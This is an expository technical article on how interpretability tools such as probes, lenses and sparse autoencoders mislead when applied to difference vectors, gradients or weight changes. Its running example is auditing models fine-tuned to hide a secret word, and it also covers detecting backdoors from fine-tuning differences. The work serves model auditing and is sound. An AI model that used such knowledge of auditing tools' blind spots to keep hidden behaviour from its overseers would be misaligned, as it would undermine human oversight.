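# What goes wrong when interpretability tools are applied to objects they were not fit on

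## The tools, what each is fitted to, and what they are later applied to

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, passes them through a stack of layers, and ends with a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Interpretability is the study of what happens in between, and its tools convert the intermediate vectors into something a person can read, such as a yes-or-no label, a ranked list of words or a paragraph of description. Most of these tools were designed for the vectors that a single model computes while it processes ordinary text. Researchers now also apply them to differences between averaged vectors, differences between two models' vectors, gradients, and changes to a model's weights. The output looks much the same in every case, and the tools give no error message when the input is unusual. People use these outputs to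 search models for hidden behaviour, so it matters whether the outputs still mean anything.

### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position, usually a few thousand numbers long. Most of the tools below take their activations from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

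$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term carries information between token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added. The MLP, a small network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors. At the bottom of the stack, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the top, a final normalisation and multiplication by the output matrix $W_U$ turn it into scores over the vocabulary.

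The stream is a sum, so it is natural to try to isolate its parts by subtraction. A popular working hypothesis goes further and treats an activation as approximately $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where each concept $i$ has a fixed direction $\phi_i$ and a strength $\alpha_i$ that depends on the text. If that held exactly, subtracting two activations that differ in a single concept would leave only that concept's direction. Much tool reuse depends on this hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's unproven ones.

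The running example is a model with a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word, such as "smile", but never states it. They made twenty such models, one for each word. The training conversations contain three to five turns of hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to produce. An auditor who did not know the word could look for it in the model's activations, using a different method with each tool.

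### Probes and lenses

A linear probe is a classifier of the form $\hat{y} = g(w^\top h + b)$, where $g$ converts a raw score into a prediction. Researchers collect activations from one layer, label each one, and choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise errors. For the Taboo model, the labels might be "withholding a fact" and "not withholding a fact". The offset $b$, which gets less attention than the direction $w$, sets the position of the decision boundary for vectors distributed like the training activations.

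The logit lens needs no fitting. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and tried it on the activations of GPT-2. It sends an intermediate activation straight to the model's output stage:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens from the full model. The model's true output is the normalised sum of $h_\ell$ and everything the later layers add to it, and the logit lens sets those later additions to zero. Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 32 of the Taboo models, averaged each token's probability over the whole response, removed the tokens the model had written, and took the highest-ranked remaining tokens as guesses at the secret.

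Even in its standard use, the logit lens is arguably a reused tool, because training shaped $W_U$ to decode vectors from the last layer and the lens applies it to vectors from the middle layers. Belrose and colleagues point out that what the later layers add may be far from zero on average, in which case the lens leaves out a constant that the output stage normally receives. They also point out that the coordinates drift from layer to layer.

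Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The lens's parameters, including the constant $b_\ell$, were fit by minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the lens's output and the model's final prediction. Where possible, the text came from the validation set of the model's original training. Fitting the lens took 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens, or about 65 million tokens. The resulting lens suits whole activations from layer $\ell$, and it adds $b_\ell$ whatever the input is.

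The Jacobian lens replaces the learned correction with a measured one. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues. A small nudge to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer stream at that position and every later one, and the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates the nudge to the shift. With $L$ for the final layer, $s$ for the position where the shift appears and $p$ for the prompt, the lens takes the average of these matrices and then reads the result as the logit lens would:

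$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;s\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The method averages the derivatives over positions and over one thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. This is meant to separate a general disposition to produce a word from how that disposition is used in one particular context. The calculation needs no labels, but it does depend on the prompts, because each derivative describes the model's behaviour near an activation that ordinary text produced.

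### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the two halves as

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder scores every latent (dictionary entry) against the input, adds the encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the scores to zero and lets none go negative. The decoder multiplies each surviving coefficient by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises

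$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1\,\big]$$

over activations from a large corpus, so the dictionary has to rebuild its input while using few latents. Newer designs enforce the sparsity differently. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and top-$k$ SAEs keep only the $k$ highest scores.

Older sparse-coding methods solved a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE's encoder instead predicts the coefficients in one step, which makes the method practical for language models. This prediction is a learned shortcut, with biases and thresholds fitted to activations from the training corpus. Cywiński and colleagues used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 32 from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. The dictionary was fitted before the Taboo models existed.

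### Tools that answer in words

A Patchscope uses the model as its own interpreter. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take an activation $h_i^\ell$ from one run and write it, possibly after some transformation $f$, over the activation at a chosen layer and position in a second run:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell).$$

The second run has a prompt that encourages the model to name what it has received. One such prompt repeats a few arbitrary tokens with arrows between them ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), and the patched vector sits at the question mark. In this form the method requires no training data, but the layers after the patch must be able to process the vector as though it belonged there. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that those layers can contribute information of their own, so a correct answer shows that someone can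 decode the fact from the vector with the model's help, but not that the vector alone contains all of it.

Activation verbalizers go a step further and train a language model for the job. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model under study to answer questions about activations that they insert into its prompt. Insertion takes place after the second layer, at placeholder tokens, by the rule

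$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector under study and $h_i$ is the placeholder's own activation. Dividing by $\|v_i\|$ gives every inserted vector the same relative size, whatever its source. An auditor of the Taboo model would insert that model's activations and ask the oracle for the secret word. The oracle was trained on roughly a million examples of three kinds: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involved predicting the text just before or after the tokens that produced the inserted activations. All the training activations came from the original model, at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth, and none came from a fine-tuned version. The designers nonetheless listed SAE directions and differences between activations among the inputs they wanted the oracle to handle.

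Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) get by without questions and answers. In the design of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model, the verbalizer, writes a description $z$ of an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Joint training minimises

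$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big],$$

with AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor. Before this stage the two models practise on summaries of text snippets that another model has written, because an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense. The activations come from pretraining-like text at one middle-to-late layer, and the researchers rescale each to length one. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|_2^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned that average would score zero, and a perfect one would score one.

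### Gradient-based attribution

Attribution methods ask which parts of a model's computation drive some output. They start from a single number $M$, for instance the model's score for the token "smile". Activation patching then swaps one activation $a$ for its counterpart $a' = a + \delta$ from a different prompt, reruns the rest of the model, and records the change. That takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has a great many. Attribution patching replaces the reruns with a straight-line estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets the two quantities side by side, and they come to

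$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \delta^\top \nabla_a M.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ lists how fast $M$ changes as each entry of $a$ changes. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect for a given pair of prompts. Relevance patching, a variant used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), keeps the same product but computes the gradient with modified rules for the backward pass.

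Attribution patching needs no training. It is checked against activation patching, which uses replacement values that the model computes on another prompt. *AtP* defines activation patching to exclude artificial values, such as a vector of zeros.

### The objects that come later

The mean-difference direction is probably the most familiar of the newcomers. It is the average activation on one set of prompts $P$ minus the average on a contrasting set $Q$:

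$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x\in P}[h_\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in Q}[h_\ell(x)].$$

For the Taboo model, $P$ might contain requests for a hint and $Q$ unrelated small talk. Researchers call $v$ a steering vector when they add a multiple of it to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Projecting an activation onto $v$ can also give a probe score, so the same vector can be a tool in one study and an object of interpretation in another.

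An activation difference compares two models on identical input. With $j$ for the token position,

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j},$$

the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's. Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), computed it at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of pretraining text and averaged over the samples at each position. Their fine-tuned models included Taboo models with the words "smile", "leaf" and "gold". They passed the averages through the logit lens as it stood, and through a Patchscope after multiplying them by a factor that a language model had picked for them.

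The gradient $g = \nabla_{h_\ell} M$, used earlier in attribution, can also be studied directly. For example, an auditor with some candidate words could take the gradient of the score for "smile" with respect to the layer-32 activation. The result would have the same number of entries as the activation.

Fine-tuning changes the weights before it changes any activation, and the weight difference is simply

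$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this a task vector, since adding it in full to the original model gives back the fine-tuned one. For a single layer it is a matrix $\Delta W$. In the Taboo models that matrix has a special form, because Cywiński and colleagues trained them with a memory-saving variant of low-rank adaptation. This technique, from *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside them. In the notation of *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the update is

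$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{n_{\text{out}}\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n_{\text{in}}}.$$

The Taboo models have rank $r = 8$. At that rank, the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,000 trainable parameters, compared with nearly 17 million for a full update. Each row of $A$ measures the layer's input along one direction, and the update adds the matching column of $B$ to the output in proportion to that measurement. When the layer writes to the residual stream, each column of $B$ has as many entries as an activation there.

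### Why anyone reuses a tool

The simplest reason researchers apply a tool to objects it was not fit on is that the vectors have the same length. A logit lens multiplies a vector by a matrix, so it works on any vector with the right number of entries. Arad and colleagues note that researchers have already applied the lens to weights and gradients, and they themselves apply it to SAE decoder directions.

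Training time is another reason to reuse a tool on models it was not fit on. Karvonen and colleagues spent 10 hours of H100 time (a data-centre GPU) training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. That is manageable for a laboratory studying one model, but less so for an auditor with twenty Taboo models. Belrose and colleagues present transferring lenses to fine-tuned models partly as a way to avoid retraining the lenses. Public collections of prefitted tools also encourage reuse. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses prefitted Jacobian lens matrices from a public repository for three open models.

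Sometimes there is too little data to fit a new tool. Someone could train a dictionary on activation differences, because there are millions of them, one for every token. But a mean-difference direction is a single vector, and a fine-tuning run produces a single weight difference. An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning changed may also prefer an SAE trained on the original model to a new, unlabeled dictionary, because the existing SAE can give both models a common set of latents, many of them already labeled.

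### Three ways of being out of place

People often put all of this down to "distribution shift", which blurs together situations that have little in common.

When researchers apply the Gemma Scope dictionary to the Taboo model, the input is an ordinary activation from a model processing ordinary text. The only irregularity is that the dictionary was fit on a different model. The activation still has the usual size and contains the routine content that activations share. How badly the dictionary fits depends on how far fine-tuning moved the activations, which a researcher can measure.

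Mean-difference directions and activation differences have the same dimension and units as activations, but there is generally no prompt on which the residual stream would equal one of them. Subtraction removes whatever the two sides have in common, while the tools' biases, thresholds and assumptions about scale and sign came from vectors that still contained it. This mismatch can arise with only one model. The Taboo model's mean-difference direction would differ in this way from the activations used to train an SAE, even if the SAE was trained on the Taboo model itself. An activation difference fed to an SAE trained on the original model has this problem in addition to the mismatch between models.

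Gradients and weight matrices differ from activations in type. A gradient has one entry for each entry of an activation, but its entries are rates, the change in a score per unit of activation, so reading it as a state of the model needs separate justification. A weight matrix maps one vector to another, so someone has to extract a vector before any of these tools can be applied, perhaps a column of $B$ or the product $\Delta W x$ for some chosen input $x$. Different choices can lead to different readings of the same fine-tuning run.

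## What the algebra of each tool predicts for difference vectors

Let $T(h)$ be a tool's output on an activation $h$. An auditor comparing two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, usually wants to know how the output changed, which is $T(h_1)-T(h_2)$. Feeding the tool the difference $\delta = h_1-h_2$ gives $T(\delta)$ instead. The two are equal for every pair of activations only if $T$ is linear, which means that it adds no constant, scales its output in proportion to its input, and treats positive and negative inputs alike. None of the tools in common use is quite linear, but each departs from linearity in a known way, so a few lines of algebra can predict much of what will go wrong.

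It helps to split an activation into $h = m + r$, where $m$ is the average activation over ordinary text and $r$ is the part that depends on the particular text. The average is not small. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) illustrates its method on "highly anisotropic" activations, which bunch together in one region of the space instead of spreading evenly around zero. Subtraction cancels the bunching:

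$$\delta = (m+r_1)-(m+r_2) = r_1-r_2.$$

If the two activations come from two models, subtracting one from the other cancels most of $m$ and leaves only the change that fine-tuning made to it. The tools still apply the constants they use to offset $m$.

### Linear probes

The probe is the easiest case. Its raw score is $w^\top h + b$, so the change in score between two activations is

$$(w^\top h_1+b)-(w^\top h_2+b) = w^\top\delta,$$

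with no approximation. Suppose a probe for "withholding a fact" has $b=-6$, and gives the original model's activation a score of $-1$ and the Taboo model's a score of $+1$. Through the usual logistic function those scores become probabilities of 27% and 73%. Here $w^\top\delta=2$, and the odds of "withholding" have risen by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. Someone who runs $\delta$ through the probe unchanged gets $2-6=-4$, or a probability of 2%, and concludes that fine-tuning had nothing to do with withholding.

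Dropping the offset gives the correct change in score, but the decision threshold doesn't apply to that change. A change of 2 could equally take the score from $-9$ to $-7$, with both activations well on the "not withholding" side. So $w^\top\delta$ measures how much the probe's score changed, but not where it started.

Preprocessing can bring the offset back unnoticed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from models that reason in writing before answering. They first took the common step of standardising each coordinate, subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$. In a difference $\delta$, the mean cancels but the division remains, so the correct weights for $\delta$ are $w$ divided coordinate by coordinate by $\sigma$. Code that standardises $\delta$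 as if it were an activation brings the offset back by subtracting a mean that $\delta$ no longer contains.

Even when the arithmetic is right, a higher probe score need not mean more of the concept. Suppose ordinary activations have two coordinates, $h=(c+n,\;n)$, where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is unrelated variation. The ideal probe for these activations is $w=(1,-1)$, since $w^\top h=c$. Its second weight serves only to cancel $n$. Strengthening the concept moves the activation along $(1,0)$, so the probe's weights differ from the concept's own direction. If fine-tuning added $\delta=(0,-2)$, which changes only the second coordinate, the probe score would rise by 2 with the concept unchanged.

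Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about classifiers for brain imaging, and gave a way to get from the filter to the direction: multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the coordinates vary together. In the example, with $c$ and $n$ independent and with variances $V_c$ and $V_n$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w=\begin{pmatrix}V_c+V_n & V_n\\ V_n & V_n\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}V_c\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

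The gap is large in real models. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the weights and the corrected direction for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between the two vectors was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The corrected direction and the plain difference between the two classes' means had a median cosine of 0.99. The low cosines are more informative than this agreement, which follows from the formula for the classical linear classifier. The weights were also less stable than the mean difference. When the researchers refitted each probe on different subsets of questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, against 0.99 for the mean difference.

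The practical rule is to measure with $w$ and to interpret or steer with the mean difference. Passing $w$ through a lens to learn what the probe "detects" also decodes the part that cancels noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and reports that mean differences worked better than the probes tested for training an image classifier to stop relying on the background. It adds that the mean difference estimates the concept's direction provided the change follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. A Taboo direction built from hint requests and small talk would fail that condition badly, since the two sets of prompts also differ in topic and tone. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe fits every training activation and not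 just two averages, so it may separate the classes better.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Most recent open models normalise the final vector by dividing it by its own length. With $d$ for the number of entries and $g$ for a learned gain on each coordinate,

$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\sqrt d\;g\odot\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

Multiplying $x$ by any positive number doesn't change the logit lens's output, so a difference of length 0.01 gives the same tokens and probabilities as one of length 100 in the same direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which compares ways to find backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on), explicitly rescales every direction to length $\sqrt d$ before decoding it.

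What should the lens have returned? Let $z(h)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$ be the scores before they become probabilities. Differentiating the normalisation gives the change that a small $\delta$ makes when someone adds it to $h$:

$$z(h+\delta)-z(h)\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt d}{\|h\|}\,W_U\Big(g\odot\big(\delta-(\hat h^\top\delta)\,\hat h\big)\Big),\qquad \hat h=\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

With $\theta$ for the angle between $\delta$ and $h$, the same expression in terms of lens readings is

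$$z(h+\delta)-z(h)\;\approx\;\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|h\|}\Big[z(\delta)-\cos\theta\;z(h)\Big].$$

The logit lens on $\delta$ returns only $z(\delta)$. It leaves out the factor in front and the term that follows.

The missing factor makes negligible differences look important. Take an activation of length 100 and a difference of length 1 at right angles to it. Suppose $z(\delta)$ is 15 for "smile" and about 0 for every other token in a vocabulary of 256,000, roughly the size of Gemma 2's. The lens then gives "smile" a probability of 93%. The real change in the score for "smile" is $15/100=0.15$, which raises its odds by 16%, for example from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.16 in 10,000.

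The missing term matters when $\delta$ points partly along $h$. If fine-tuning only made an activation 10% longer, then $\delta=0.1h$, and the lens prints the same tokens as it does for $h$. The true change is zero, because the normalisation removes the extra length. When $\delta$ is close to perpendicular to $h$, the ranking of tokens is right and only the magnitudes are wrong. Token lists from a difference are more reliable than the probabilities printed beside them.

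This lens preserves sign, since $z(-\delta)=-z(\delta)$. The tokens that $\delta$ pushes down are at the bottom of the list, where few people look. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode both $+x$ and $-x$ for directions taken from weight changes, whose sign is arbitrary, but only $+x$ for mean activation differences, whose sign is meaningful. A further problem with GPT-2 and other older models is that their normalisation adds a learned constant after rescaling, and this constant contributes the same scores to every reading, including the reading of a difference.

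Applying the lens to both activations and subtracting the scores, $z(h_1)-z(h_2)$, fixes the problem exactly. A steering vector doesn't come from a single pair of activations, but a researcher can add it to a sample of ordinary activations and average the changes in the scores. For a vector from a middle layer, both methods measure a change in the lens's reading, and the remaining layers could still process $\delta$ differently before it reaches the output.

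Given a difference vector $\delta$, the tuned lens passes $A_\ell\delta+b_\ell$ to the output stage. As $\delta$ shrinks, the reading approaches the tokens for $b_\ell$ alone, so the tuned lens gives nearly the same list for every faint difference, whatever its direction. The logit lens fails in the opposite way, by scaling a faint difference up to full size.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical study of the Jacobian lens, give a formula that explains where such a constant comes from. The best straight-line prediction of a final vector $y$ from an activation $h$, judged by squared error, is $W^*h+b^*$ with

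$$W^*=\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},\qquad b^*=\mathbb E[y]-W^*m.$$

The constant ensures that the average activation maps to the average output. Tuned lenses minimise a different error, so the formula is only an analogy, but $b_\ell$ has the same role. A difference vector that doesn't contain the average doesn't need the constant. The fix is to remove $b_\ell$ and then set the scale from a real activation, as with the logit lens.

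Even with the constant removed, $\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$ can cause errors when a fine-tuned model moves its activations along a direction in which ordinary activations hardly vary. The training data barely constrain the matrix along such directions, and the inverse turns small sampling errors into large entries. Tuned lenses presumably share some of this weakness.

### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose one latent's encoder bias is $+80$, and the shared component $m$ contributes $-80$ to its score. On ordinary activations these cancel, so the score depends only on the text. Suppose also that the text contributes 5 in $h_1$ and 3 in $h_2$, and that, for now, the encoder sets negative scores to zero.

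| Input to the encoder | Contribution of the input | Score after adding the bias |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −75 | 5 |
| $h_2$ | −77 | 3 |
| $\delta=h_1-h_2$ | 2 | 82 |
| the zero vector | 0 | 80 |
| $10\,\delta$ | 20 | 100 |

The correct answer is $5-3=2$, but the encoder returns 82 for the difference, because its bias alone contributes 80 even when the input is zero. A bias of this size occurs in practice. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) reports a latent with a bias of 86.20 in a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

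Difference vectors are typically much shorter than activations, but rescaling them does not fix the problem, as the last row shows. Multiplying $\delta$ by ten turns the 2 into 20 but does not restore the missing $-80$. Mayne and colleagues likewise argue that a steering vector scaled up to a normal length still lacks the components that every activation contains.

Deleting the bias works for this latent but not for others. Because the encoder cuts off at zero, many latents are inactive on both $h_1$ and $h_2$. A latent that scores $-7$ on $h_2$ and $-4$ on $h_1$ has a coefficient of zero on both, but without the bias it scores $+3$ on the difference and appears active. For a latent that goes from $-3$ to $5$, the coefficient rises by 5 while the bias-free score is 8. Adding $m$ back to $\delta$ before encoding avoids the spurious 80, but the result then depends on how far each latent normally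 is from its cut-off.

Then there is sign. Any latent that is stronger in $h_2$ than in $h_1$ should have a negative coefficient in the difference, and the encoder cannot return one. A fall from 5 to 3 comes out as zero, even after someone has dealt with the bias. The fall may also reappear under another name. Suppose a second latent's encoder direction points almost the opposite way, so that a contribution of $-2$ to the first latent is a contribution of about $+1.6$ to the second. The decomposition then omits the latent that really changed and lists one that may have been silent on both prompts. "Less directness" could come out as "more evasion", say, in a model where no evasion took place. (Mayne and colleagues found a pair like this, with a cosine of $-0.82$.)

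Outside a context, the vector does not determine which of those readings is correct and which is an artefact. Mayne and colleagues point out that adding the same steering vector to one activation might weaken an active latent, while adding it to another might switch on the latent's opposite. They suggest that the interpretation of a steering vector may depend on the activations it is added to.

Encoding both sides before subtracting avoids the problems with the bias, the missing mean and the sign, because each input is an ordinary activation and differences between coefficients can be negative. The decoder's constant also cancels. But this method introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one, which matters most when $\delta$ is small compared with the errors. Learned thresholds can also distort the result somewhat. In the dictionary that Mayne and colleagues used, they ran from 1.12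 to 9.86. With a threshold of 4, the score of 3 counts as zero, so the worked example gives $5-0=5$ instead of 2, which is the correct difference between the dictionary's coefficients but exaggerates the difference between the activations.

### Averages that resemble no activation

A mean-difference direction is computed by averaging activations and then subtracting one average from another, and the averaging alone can cause problems. If half of the activations are at $(10,0)$ and half are at $(0,10)$, their average is $(5,5)$. No activation is at that point, and the average has a length of about 7.1, while each activation has a length of 10. The effect is stronger with many unrelated texts. If the text-specific parts $r_i$ are independent and have typical length $R$, the average of $N$ of them has a length of about $R/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 samples, this is 1% of $R$, so the average activation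 is close to $m$.

Researchers average on purpose, to cancel what varies and keep what is common. A linear probe is indifferent to this, because averaging its scores and scoring the average give the same number. An SAE isn't. Take a latent that scores 20 on one prompt in ten and $-10$ on the rest. Its average coefficient is 2. The average activation scores $0.1\times20-0.9\times10=-7$, so the encoder returns zero. With a plain cut-off at zero the error always runs in this direction,

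$$\max(0,\mathbb E[s])\;\le\;\mathbb E[\max(0,s)],$$

where $s$ is the latent's score. Features that fire rarely but strongly are the ones most likely to vanish. The order of operations should therefore be to encode every prompt, average the coefficients within each set, and only then subtract.

Averaging difference vectors can also remove a causal effect that the individual vectors had. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas inserted reasoning states into a run without written reasoning, then built a direction from the states that led the model to the right answer and those that did not. Rotating one activation toward the question's own direction raised Llama's accuracy across the tasks from 46% to 85%, and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. When they instead averaged the directions within each task and used the average for all of its questions, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better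 than with no intervention. The useful part was evidently specific to each question, and a lens or dictionary applied to the average could not have recovered it.

### The Jacobian lens

On paper, the Jacobian lens suits differences better than any other lens. Let $f$ be the computation from layer $\ell$ to the final layer, and $J_f(h)$ its matrix of derivatives at $h$. Yan and colleagues start from the standard expansion

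$$f(h+\delta)=f(h)+J_f(h)\,\delta+o(\|\delta\|),$$

in which the last term becomes negligible compared with $\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks. Subtract $f(h)$ and what is left is the effect of the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues give this as their reason for using the lens on mean activation differences: if the activation shifted by $\delta$, the final vector would shift by roughly $J_\ell\delta$. No constant needs removing, and subtraction has not taken away anything the formula relied on. The usual application, to a whole activation, is arguably the harder one to defend. It extends a rule about small nudges to a vector as large as $h$, and leaves out the constant $b^*$ that the best straight-line fit would include.

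How small $\delta$ must be depends on how sharply $f$ curves near $h$. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the linear term and roughly quadruples the leading error. A light fine-tune may keep $\delta$ small enough, while a steering vector scaled to several times its natural length may not. The error also depends on how many layers remain. Yan and colleagues measured the error from curvature at each layer of Qwen3-8B and found that it shrank toward the output.

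The larger difficulty is that $J_\ell$ is an average over many prompts and positions, not the derivative at $h$. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. In one of their constructions, every individual matrix stretches some directions far more than others, but those directions vary randomly from matrix to matrix, so the average stretches all directions equally. They also computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models and plotted them alongside their mean to show how much the mean can differ from the individual Jacobians.

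For a direction $v$ of length one, they break the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\|=\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a nudge along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how steady the effect is across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and how consistent it is across contexts ($\rho_c$). If $\rho_\tau = 1$, a direction with an effect of 10 in every context but a consistency of 0.1 gets a response of 1, while a direction with an effect of 2 and perfect consistency gets 2. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the lens maps it to zero however strong it is.

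Averaging the differences as well makes this worse. The average first-order effect of fine-tuning over contexts is $\mathbb E[J_f(h)\,\delta(h)]$. Multiplying the average Jacobian by the average difference gives $\mathbb E[J_f(h)]\;\mathbb E[\delta(h)]$, which omits any covariance between the two. Suppose, in one dimension, that half of the contexts have a derivative of $+1$ and a difference of $+1$, and the other half have $-1$ and $-1$. Fine-tuning raises the output by 1 in every context, but both averages are zero, and so is their product. This omission is most likely to matter for behaviours that depend on context, such as backdoors.

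According to Yan and colleagues, the average Jacobian would equal $W^*$, the slope of the best straight-line fit, if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They derive a correction for other distributions. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and prefer to describe the lens by the three factors above. Their description is more useful for difference vectors because none of $a$, $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ depends on how much ordinary activations vary along $v$. They also prove that a direction the lens favours may account for almost none of that variation. So the Jacobian lens can respond properly to a change along a direction in which ordinary activations rarely vary, where a regression has little data to fit.

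The output stage then normalises $J_\ell\delta$, which erases its length, as it does for the logit lens. If averaging has cancelled nearly all of a difference's effect, the normalisation scales the small remainder up to full size, and the resulting token list looks like any other. One way to avoid this is to skip the normalisation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that a token's score is, up to a scaling factor, the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector for that token. The inner product is linear, so $v_{\text{smile}}^\top\delta$ is the change in the "smile" score before normalisation. The same paper decomposes vectors, including steering vectors, into non-negative combinations of these token vectors. On a difference, this procedure has the same problem with sign as the SAE, so it is sensible to run it on both $\delta$ and $-\delta$.

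Attempts to improve the average have so far still produced one matrix per layer, so an effect that reverses between contexts can still cancel. Yan and colleagues got better readings of intermediate concepts by averaging only over the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives. The J++-lens, developed by Ayonrinde and Lindsey and adopted by Petrowitsch and colleagues, sorts activations into eight clusters, averages within each, and combines the results with weights fitted on labelled tasks. The lens and the difference vectors also come from different token positions. The standard code for the lens skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt because activations there have unusual statistics, but the mean activation differences that Petrowitsch and colleagues pass through it come from the first five.

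### Patchscopes and verbalizers

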